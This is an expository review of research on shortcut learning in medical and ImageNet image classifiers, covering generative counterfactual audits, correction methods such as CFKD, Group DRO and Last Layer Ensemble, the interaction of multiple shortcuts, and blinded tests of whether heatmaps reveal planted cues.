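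The pink tint often covered the whole image, which suggested a difference in lighting or colour balance. To test this, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula instead of a generator. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, but the dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC (42% of pairs). How often a cue appears is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a classifier reacts to it.

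This is good evidence that colour balance affects the classifiers, and few doctors would defend colour balance as a reason for a diagnosis. The researchers could not edit most of the other cues separately, so the evidence for those cues comes from the generated pairs.

The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret because it could reflect the patient's skin tone, the lighting or the camera settings. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports further tests that changed the brightness of the images. The conclusions varied considerably with the method, and the thesis does not settle the cause. It also cites a later study suggesting that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. The brown spots may therefore be useful evidence, although the guidelines do not yet include them.

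### Google's panel and the eyeliner

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) studied eight classifiers at Google. Their method, StylEx, changes one attribute at a time, whereas the dermatologists in the Seattle study saw every change at once and had to separate them.

StylEx describes each image by a long list of numbers, many of which each control one visible attribute. Its generator learns to rebuild images while preserving the classifier's output, so the list should include the attributes the classifier uses. A program raises and lowers each number, rebuilds the image and records how the output changes. It ranks the numbers by how often they move the output by more than 0.15, and discards any that push it in opposite directions.

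Three classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye, three used pictures of the retina and two used chest X-rays. The researchers aimed for classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but those for high blood sugar and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71. Explanations of such weak classifiers may contain little information about the disease.

A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinicians reviewed the attributes. The clinicians were an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a chest radiologist for the X-rays. They first said what had changed in each image, and the whole panel then discussed why the change might help the classifier. In Google's summary of the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list four categories for sorting the attributes: a known association, one known in the literature that may need more statistical work, a new association, and a probable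 confounder or other bias. Some examples:

| Classifier's task | Change in the image | Effect on the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cataract** | Spokes in the lens | More likely | Known sign |
| **Low haemoglobin** | Thicker eyeliner | More likely | Probable confounder, because make-up use varies with sex and age |
| **High blood sugar** | Paler eyelid edge | More likely | Possible new sign, perhaps of a gland disease linked to diabetes |
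| **High blood sugar** | Thicker ring around the cornea | Less likely | Possible bias, because the sickest patients had left the screening programme |
| **Patient identifies as Black** | Higher collarbones | Less likely | Probable confounder, linked to how the X-ray was taken |

The evidence behind these interpretations varies. The researchers found that the eyeliner change also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. This supports the panel's explanation, because low haemoglobin is more common in women of reproductive age.

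The panel expected higher collarbones to raise the predicted chance that a patient was Black, because collarbones appear higher on X-rays taken at a hospital bedside and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates. Instead, higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance. White patients turned out to be relatively more common among the bedside X-rays in this dataset, which would explain the result, but the panel could have found a plausible explanation for an effect in either direction.

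The same problem affects an attribute of the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays. The paper links abnormality to overexposed images in one place and underexposed images in another. The panel's explanation, that bedside X-rays vary more in exposure and come from sicker patients, would fit both links.

The pale eyelid edge shows how much the sorting depends on judgement. The panel treated it as a possible sign of disease, but also noted that make-up, hygiene or irritants could explain it. The eyeliner was found in the same collection of photographs, on the same part of the face. Evidence beyond the generated images, such as a study of patients without make-up, would be needed to decide whether the pale edge is a sign of disease.

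### Cues the generator adds or leaves out

A difference between two generated images might come from the generator rather than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by comparing two generated versions with each other, so that any distortion common to both would cancel out. They also retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes varied. The colour test is the strongest check because it did not involve a generator.

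Weng and colleagues check their method on models whose bias they control. They create three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images showing disease contain a suspected cue, such as a pacemaker, and train a diagnostic model on each. They then use generated images to add or remove the cue and measure the change in each model's confidence. If the edits work as intended, the change should be largest in the model trained on the most biased data. The experiment tests a known shortcut, because the generator needs labelled examples of pacemakers to learn to remove them.

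Finding out what a generator has missed is harder. DeGrave warns that his generators probably struggle to alter large shapes, for example to change the size of a lesion. This gap could be serious, because Bissoto and colleagues found signs of reliance on lesion size. The audit also contains little about rare features, such as stitches or the coloured patches in some ISIC images.

Physicians can miss cues too, so an audit of this kind can reveal unknown shortcuts but cannot show that a classifier has none. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. Google's experts saw some changes they could not describe or explain.

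### Adding diseases to chest X-rays

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used generated images to test whether X-ray models confuse one disease with another. Many such models predict several findings at once. If sicker patients tend to have several diseases, a model can learn to raise all its predictions whenever it detects one disease.

RoentMod combines two existing tools. The first, RoentGen, is a diffusion model trained on images from a Boston hospital that creates chest X-rays from text descriptions. The second lets a diffusion model edit an existing image from a text prompt. A user supplies a real X-ray and a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and RoentMod adds the finding in under two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Unlike the methods above, it does not use the classifier under test.

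A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in 76% and 70%.

The realism score is weak evidence because the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* also reports that radiologists detected few synthetic X-rays when viewing them one at a time. An image can therefore look real to an expert and still contain traces that a network detects.

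RoentMod also added findings that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other diseases.

The researchers then added six different diseases, one at a time, to normal X-rays and ran four published models on the images. Adding any one disease changed every model's predictions for all the others. To compare models, they converted predictions to percentiles, so a rise from the 20th to the 80th percentile counts as 60. In ElixrB, a model pretrained on a large collection, adding an unrelated disease raised the predictions for pneumonia and lung fluid by 58 to 75 percentiles. Another large model, Ark+, relied least on unrelated findings, but adding a lung mass still raised its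 other predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Some of this is probably shortcut learning, but RoentMod's unrequested additions make it unclear how much. If an edited X-ray also shows an enlarged heart, a model is correct to report it. Both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to report lung fluid regardless of which disease RoentMod had added, and they might have been reacting to traces of the editing. To test this, one could run normal X-rays through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal chest and see whether the models' predictions of lung fluid still rise.

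Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real NIH X-rays together with edited versions. On test images from the NIH and the Boston hospital, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real NIH X-rays. On images from two other collections, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. These latter results are better evidence, because they come from real X-rays that neither the classifier nor RoentGen had trained on. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on those two collections.

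The retraining also made the model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present. Each edited X-ray was meant to show one added disease, and the model had apparently learned from these images that diseases exclude each other, which is a new shortcut. The researchers suggest adding several diseases to the same image.

### Asking whether the diagnosis should have changed

Bender and colleagues use counterfactual images to correct a classifier without anyone naming the cue. In their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher compares each altered image with the original and decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the program adds the altered image to the training data with the original label and retrains the classifier.

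The letter P from the earlier example might appear on 10 of 100 healthy films and 90 of 100 pneumonia films. To make the model label a healthy film as pneumonia, the generator prints a P on a copy of it. A radiologist sees that the lungs are still healthy, so the program adds the copy as another healthy example. After 80 such additions, there are 90 healthy films with the letter and 90 without. If the generator also erases the letter from copies of 80 pneumonia films and the radiologist says they still show pneumonia, adding them balances that class too, and the letter no longer predicts the label.

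The radiologist only has to judge the diagnosis and need not notice the letter, as a person drawing a feedback mask must. CFKD can also create combinations that are missing from the data, such as a healthy film with a P when no real healthy film has one. The Seattle team's first dataset was missing combinations of this kind.

The teacher can be a person, but Bender and colleagues concede that people cannot practically judge thousands of images in large experiments. A model trained on data without the shortcut can judge them instead, as can a program that uses masks of the relevant areas to check whether the changes fall inside them. These substitutes are useful for testing CFKD, but anyone who already had such a model or masks would need the method less. Tests with substitutes also don't show how well CFKD works with busy clinicians.

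### A comparison with scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods in April 2026:

| Method | How it corrects the model | Needs labels for the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **CFKD** | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | No |
| **Right Reason ClArC** | Penalises sensitivity to the cue's concept vector | Yes |
| **Projective ClArC** | Removes the cue's signal from the activations | Yes |
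| **Group DRO** | Gives more weight to groups with high error | Yes |
| **Deep feature reweighting** | Retrains the last layer on equally sized groups | Yes |

Earlier tests had often used large datasets or validation sets with plenty of counterexamples. Delzer and Bender deliberately used small training and validation sets in which the cue was very strongly linked to the label. They used artificial and real images and made two versions of each dataset, one with the cue distributed symmetrically across the classes and one without. They ran each method that needs labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps.

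The three methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved the models most consistently. This evidence is useful but not independent, because both researchers had helped to develop CFKD.

SpRAy has difficulty with very small groups, and even a low error rate can leave such a group with mostly wrong images. Suppose 500 images contain the cue and 5 do not. If the clustering wrongly assigns 2% of the 500 to the small group, that group will contain 10 wrong images and at most 5 correct ones. A concept vector fitted to these labels may point in the wrong direction, and Group DRO would give extra weight to the wrong images.

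Scarce data causes problems even when the labels are correct. Deep feature reweighting needs groups of equal size, so if the smallest of four groups has 5 images, it can use only 20 in total. Small groups also make it difficult to choose settings. Delzer and Bender decided how long to train the ClArC models by averaging the accuracy on each validation group. If one of four groups has only 4 images, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 25 points and the average by about 6, so the choice between two settings can depend on one image.

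CFKD offers feedback accuracy as another way to choose. This is the share of counterfactual images from the validation set that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 before correction and 85 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.85. It does not require labels for the cue or real examples of the rare groups, but it covers only the cues that the generator can alter. If the generator cannot change lesion size, a classifier that relies on size could still have a high feedback accuracy.

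## ImageNet photographs, where suppressing one shortcut strengthened another

The standard ImageNet collection has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, too many for people to check one heatmap at a time. Two research groups made the search manageable by asking people to judge a network's features instead of its predictions. A feature is a pattern inside the network that responds to something in the picture, such as fur or water, and people can usually tell what it responds to from a few example photographs.

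### Judging features in bulk

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They chose a version trained to resist adversarial examples because its neurons tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by the weight connecting it to the class score and kept the five neurons with the largest products.

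The researchers had five crowdworkers judge each of 1,160 features from 232 classes. The workers saw the five photographs that most activated the feature's neuron, heatmaps of the areas the neuron responded to, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three photographs of the object. They then said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the researchers called the feature spurious.

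This happened for 160 features in 93 classes. One example is the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), the workers judged all five features spurious.

Each judgement also applied to many more photographs than the workers had seen. For each spurious feature, the researchers took the 65 photographs of the class that activated it most. Workers compared the top five with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 features, most workers agreed that both sets showed the same thing. The heatmaps could therefore serve as rough masks for 52,521 photographs without anyone having to draw them.

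To test how much networks relied on each feature, Singla and Feizi added light noise to the areas under these masks. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a feature of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious areas as from noise on the objects. The drake is therefore an extreme case, but networks that ignored the surroundings would have lost much less accuracy from noise there.

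The workers found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so examining more than five features per class would probably have revealed more. Singla and Feizi also note that their method may miss cues without a specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, reviewed all 1,000 classes. Several neurons can respond to nearly the same photographs, so a list of the most important neurons may repeat one pattern and miss another. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which combines neurons into perpendicular directions that capture the main ways in which photographs of a class differ. The score for class k then splits into a sum:

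fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

Here αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l to the score of photograph x. For each of the 128 components that varied most, a program altered a plain grey image to increase that component's contribution. For each class, the researchers kept the ten components whose generated images the network classified most confidently as that class.

The reviewer, a machine-learning researcher, saw each component's generated image, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and Grad-CAM heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The reviewer needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 10,000 components, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked these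 and kept 322, in 233 classes. (Researchers have since given similar judging tasks to language models.)

The spurious features included bird feeders for the hummingbird class, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. An earlier search of all of ImageNet, which used single neurons and looser criteria, had found 630 spurious features but missed the feeder.

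To confirm that networks relied on these features, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They ranked 9 million photographs from the OpenImages collection by each component's contribution and checked those at the top. They also searched Flickr for photographs of feeders. Four networks classified pictures of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were sitting on it.

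This test avoids the artefacts that image editing introduces. However, the researchers selected photographs that the networks had got wrong, so the examples show that a cue can produce the wrong answer but not how often it does. They applied the same kind of selection to their test collection, Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues and includes only photographs that misled at least two of the four networks.

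They scored each network by how well it ranked real members of a class above photographs with only the cue. ConvNeXt-L, a large network, had an average AUC of 0.803 when trained on the standard ImageNet classes, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, have their own classes.

SpuFix subtracts a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. If a feeder contributes 4 points of a hummingbird score of 10, the corrected score is 6. SpuFix raised the AUC of the network used for the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. For ConvNeXt-L, the AUC rose only from 0.803 to 0.819. The AUCs cover cues that the reviewers had already found, so they would not show whether a model relied more on another cue after the correction.

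### Two shortcuts in one dataset

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens to one shortcut when developers suppress another. The Frankfurt X-ray project had left this question open, because the doctors noticed the age confounder only after the team had penalised the model's use of the letter R.

The UrbanCars dataset consists of images of cars pasted onto backgrounds, with a second object beside each car. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. An alley or a fireplug suggests an urban car, and a forest road or a cow suggests a country car. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues are therefore misleading at once in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 of the 8,000 reported in the UrbanCars paper's supplement.

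A network with standard training scored 97.6% on test images weighted to match the training mixture. Li and colleagues then applied correction methods that use labels for the cue, but gave them labels for only one of the two. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below each network's own score on the training mixture:

| Method | Cue with labels | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
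|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| **Group DRO** | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| **Group DRO** | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| **Balanced subsampling** | Background | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| **Balanced subsampling** | Object | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| **Deep feature reweighting** | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| **Deep feature reweighting** | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

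When given labels for only one cue, every method reduced the loss from that cue and increased the loss from the other. Balanced subsampling discards training images until the groups are equal in size. With labels for the object alone, it nearly quadrupled the loss from misleading backgrounds. When Group DRO had labels for both cues, all three losses were smaller than with standard training (10.9, 3.6 and 16.4 points), but accuracy on the training mixture fell to 91.6%.

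Methods that guess the labels had the same problem. One of them, Just Train Twice, relies on the mistakes of a briefly trained first network. When this network was trained for one pass through the data, the correction reduced the loss from backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the loss from objects to 13.3. With two passes, the losses were 23.3 points from backgrounds and 5.3 from objects.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one pass through the training data, 82.6% of the network's answers matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two passes, both figures were just over 70%. The cue that the first network's mistakes mainly reveal therefore depends on when its training stops.

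### A watermark on photographs of cartons

The researchers also found a new shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. Heatmaps showed that ResNet-50 focused on the watermark. It recognised only 48% of the cartons in ImageNet's validation set, where no carton photograph has the watermark, compared with 76% of all validation photographs.

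Li and colleagues tested the shortcut by printing a similar transparent watermark on every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall. The average probability the network gave to "carton" increased by only 7.6 points, so much of the fall probably had other causes, such as the text covering part of the object.

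CLIP also became 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons with a watermark. The researchers found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

They then trained new final layers for a ResNet-50 on altered photographs. Restyling the training photographs to discourage reliance on texture increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, and altering the backgrounds had the same effect. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so six points is three photographs. Adding random watermarks to the training photographs reduced the overall drop in accuracy caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the drop caused by mismatched backgrounds hardly changed (5.2 to 5.3 points). The evidence that one shortcut strengthens when another weakens is therefore much better for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

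### How removing one cue gives another the deciding vote

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using a genuine cue that points to the right label 80% of the time, a shortcut A that does so 95% of the time and a shortcut B that does so 90% of the time. Given the label, the three cues are independent. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted cues, then gives each cue a weight equal to its log odds:

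weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is how often the cue is right. For the genuine cue, this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A gets 2.94 and B gets 2.20. Each cue adds its weight if it points to the right label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one, and a positive total gives the right answer. For images on which the genuine cue is right, the totals are:

| Shortcuts in the image | All cues used | A removed | A and B removed |
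|---|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 6.53 | 3.59 | 1.39 |
| **A right, B wrong** | 2.13 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| **A wrong, B right** | 0.65 | 3.59 | 1.39 |
| **Both wrong** | −3.75 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

In the second row, the genuine cue and A together outweigh B. Once a developer removes A, B outweighs the genuine cue and the answer becomes wrong.

B's weight is 2.20 both before and after the correction, but its influence on the answers grows. With all three cues, the classifier takes a majority vote, so reversing B changes the answer only when A and the genuine cue disagree, which happens on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23% of images. Without A, reversing B changes the answer on every image, because B outweighs the genuine cue. An intervention test would therefore show much greater reliance on B after the correction.

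The correction also improves the third row and moves the fourth closer to zero, although the fourth answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. They also don't have to remove every shortcut. If the genuine cue were right 92% of the time, its weight would be 2.44, and removing A alone would be enough.

On ordinary test data, the correction looks like damage. Accuracy is 96.7% with all three cues, 90% without A and 80% without either shortcut.

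### When the two shortcuts overlap

Two shortcuts often have a common source. A hospital's printed letter and the shape of its film border, for example, tend to appear together. Suppose A is still right 95% of the time and B 90%, but they now tend to be right or wrong on the same images:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 89% | 6% |
| **A wrong** | 1% | 4% |

When A and B agree, the odds that they are right are 89 to 4, and the logarithm of those odds is 3.10. When they disagree, the odds favour A by 6 to 1, and the logarithm is 1.79. The weights of A and B must therefore add up to 3.10 and differ by 1.79, so A gets 2.45 and B gets 0.66. B's weight is much lower than before because most of its information is already in A.

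Reversing B now never changes an answer, because even when A and the genuine cue disagree, A outweighs the genuine cue by 2.45 − 1.39 = 1.06, which is more than B's weight of 0.66. A test that counted changed answers would therefore not detect that the classifier used B. If the developer removes A and retrains the classifier, B's weight rises to 2.20 and B decides every answer. In this case, the correction does shift the classifier's reliance from A to B.

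A more sensitive test would measure how far the score moves, since reversing B shifts it by 1.32 even when the answer stays the same. Alavi compared this kind of test with one that counts changed answers, using pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Counting changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while measuring the score found all eight shortcuts.

*MiMu* (2025) hypothesizes that a model relies less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is present, but says it is unknown how several shortcuts interact. Overlap could also explain such an effect. In the example, A's weight is 2.45 alongside the overlapping B and would be 2.94 without it.

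A developer may also fail to notice that the model now relies on another cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that evaluations usually check only whether a corrected model avoids the known shortcuts.

### Later tests of the effect and the remedy

Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks on some photographs. In the training images, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark did so 90% of the time, the same figures as for A and B. When Alavi retrained the network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

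Worst-group accuracy still rose, as the theory predicts, from 66.5% with standard training to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice again reduced the loss from backgrounds and increased the loss from objects.

These results confirm the effect that Li and colleagues found, but also show that an incomplete correction can be worthwhile. In the UrbanCars table, too, every method reduced the loss when both cues were misleading. The theory does not match deep networks exactly. In the cat and dog pictures, some groups lost 8.5 points where the theory predicted no change, apparently because the remaining shortcuts had been correcting mistakes in identifying the animal.

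Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on top of a shared network. For UrbanCars, one layer learns from images with swapped backgrounds, one from images with swapped objects and one from unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image resembles and weights the layers' scores accordingly. Separate layers help because a change that weakens one cue can make another more prominent.

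On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on the training mixture and fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy drop caused by watermarks to 6.2 points and the drop caused by mismatched backgrounds to 3.8. The developer doesn't need labels for individual images but has to know which cues to alter, so the method cannot address an unknown shortcut.

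Wang and Lu (2026) later measured a smaller gain in *Inference Dynamics*. Averaged over two types of network, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 47.7% with standard training, 68.9% with Group DRO and 72.1% with Last Layer Ensemble. Li and colleagues' figures imply about 91% when both cues are misleading. The two studies used different networks, so their results are hard to compare directly.

Wang and Lu suggest why corrections near the end of a network may be incomplete. They took an image with a cue and a copy without it, and at each layer replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. In the early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the answer. From a point typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, it no longer did, because the cue's influence had spread elsewhere. The best correction before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9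 points higher than the best one after it. Their method reached 77.3% on UrbanCars, but it requires a mask showing where the cue is.

Alavi's method, Peel, alters the suspected cues, keeps the edits that change the network's score and retrains the network on them. With exact edits to the backgrounds and objects, it reached 94.1% on UrbanCars without labels for individual images. It reached 72.0% when a language model suggested cues from the network's mistakes and an image generator edited them. Across the datasets with generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Editing the cues therefore seems to be a greater obstacle than finding them, at least for cues as easy to describe as these.

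### Reading suspicious links from a network's weights

Reviewers of ImageNet features had to look at every candidate. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, published in September 2026, describes a method that produces a short list of suspicious concepts without human labels. The method works on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches.

The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's calculations using a few active concepts out of thousands. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each concept feeds into concepts in later layers. Two concepts can be strongly linked but almost never active together, so the researchers multiply the strength of each link by the share of images in which both concepts are active.

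To search for shortcuts, the program first finds the concept with the most influence on a class's score, such as a late-layer concept for "freight car". It then examines the earlier concepts that feed into this one and counts how often each is active alongside it in photographs of the class. The photographs come from three collections to reduce the bias of any one. The program flags earlier concepts that are strongly linked to the later one but rarely active in the photographs.

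For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both, so the examples show that the method can recover known shortcuts. The paper reports only these two classes. A person still has to look at example photographs to identify each flagged concept.

To check whether the links affect predictions, they took 50 random classes and replaced the ten most strongly linked concepts with their average values. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44% for the ImageNet transformer and from 60% to 22% for CLIP, while replacing random concepts had little effect. The links therefore reflect something the networks use, but this result does not show whether the flagged concepts are shortcuts.

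The method assumes that a legitimate concept often appears with its class and a spurious one seldom does. This works for graffiti, which is absent from most photographs of freight cars. It would fail for a cue that appears in nearly every photograph of a class, such as water around ducks, which the method would count as legitimate. The method could also flag as spurious a real part of an object that photographs seldom show. Combining three collections helps only if they do not share the same bias, and photographers everywhere tend to photograph ducks on water.

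The researchers also used the transcoder to correct a classifier on Waterbirds. They kept the concepts that were active on both images with water backgrounds and images with land backgrounds, and suppressed the rest. This requires knowing the background of each image. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. They give no figures for either type of bird over water, so it is unclear whether the correction reduced accuracy on those images.

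## Blinded tests of whether people find a shortcut they were not told about

People noticed all the shortcuts described so far, but we don't know how often people missed a shortcut in other inspections. To measure how often this happens, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and show the model's explanations to people who don't know about the cue.

### Dogs on matching backgrounds

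In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran such a study with 54 people from a university mailing list, most with some machine learning experience. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells programs for recognising dog breeds. They looked at photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

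For one of the models, the researchers had replaced the background of every training photograph so that each of ten dog breeds always had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for chihuahuas. The photographs in the study had the same backgrounds, so participants could see the cue.

The researchers tried three kinds of heatmap. One showed the plain gradient, SmoothGrad averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the photograph, and integrated gradients added up gradients on the way from a black image to the photograph. The median ratings, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended selling the model.

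Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, such as one trained on random labels, and mostly cited the models' wrong answers as their reason. A model that uses a shortcut is usually right when the cue is present, so its answers don't reveal the fault.

In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, and most of the 15 heatmap methods they tried clearly emphasized the background, so the heatmaps did contain evidence of the shortcut. But no group of participants saw only the model's answers, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to the low ratings. Participants could also have given a low rating without identifying the background as the problem.

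### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Two years later, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) followed up by comparing people who knew about possible cues with people who did not. It gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis without being told that the model relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays.

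They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images in the class "pre-puberty".

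To confirm that a network used the cue, the researchers computed a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured how often the answer switched to that class:

score = P(answer is the cue's class after adding the cue | answer was another class before)

If a network assigns 200 hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty" and switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, its score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The score comes from intervening on the images, so the difference between the two groups does not depend on any explanation. The thresholds leave out networks that rely on a cue only partly, as the horse classifier probably did with its copyright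 tag.

### Three measures of reliability

Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps in three ways, all using an index of visual similarity that reaches 1 for identical pictures. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- **Known cue:** how closely a faulty network's heatmap for an image with the cue matches an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
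- **Cause for concern:** how similar the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound network are for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because a person who sees only such images has little reason to worry.
- **False alarm:** how similar the heatmaps of a sound and a faulty network are for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound network then looks faulty.

The table gives the average scores for hand X-rays. For each cue, the first column covers the three methods from the 2020 study, and the second covers guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backwards through the network.

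| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known cue** | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| **Cause for concern** | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| **False alarm** | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

When the X-ray had the tag on it, the heatmaps marked the tag fairly well, and the results for the stripes were similar. No method showed the blur clearly, even though the researchers knew where to look. Blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it, and the heatmaps could not show that kind of property.

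The cause-for-concern scores are not clear evidence that heatmaps fail to reveal an unknown cue, although Adebayo and colleagues interpret them that way. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean only weak similarity on their scale, so the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks did differ. Two sound networks might differ just as much, but the published tables do not include that comparison. In any case, the engineer in the example has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

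Guided backpropagation had the best scores for a known tag and the worst for false alarms. This is probably because its heatmaps depend so little on the model that they look much the same for a faulty network as for a sound one. In the 2020 study, the heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones.

### When the inspected images lack the cue

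In the three-input pneumonia model, the engineer can fail because gradient times input gives a missing letter zero relevance. On films without a letter, the model's heatmaps would be identical to those of a sound model that weighted haze and edge the same way but ignored the letter, so looking at more such films does not help.

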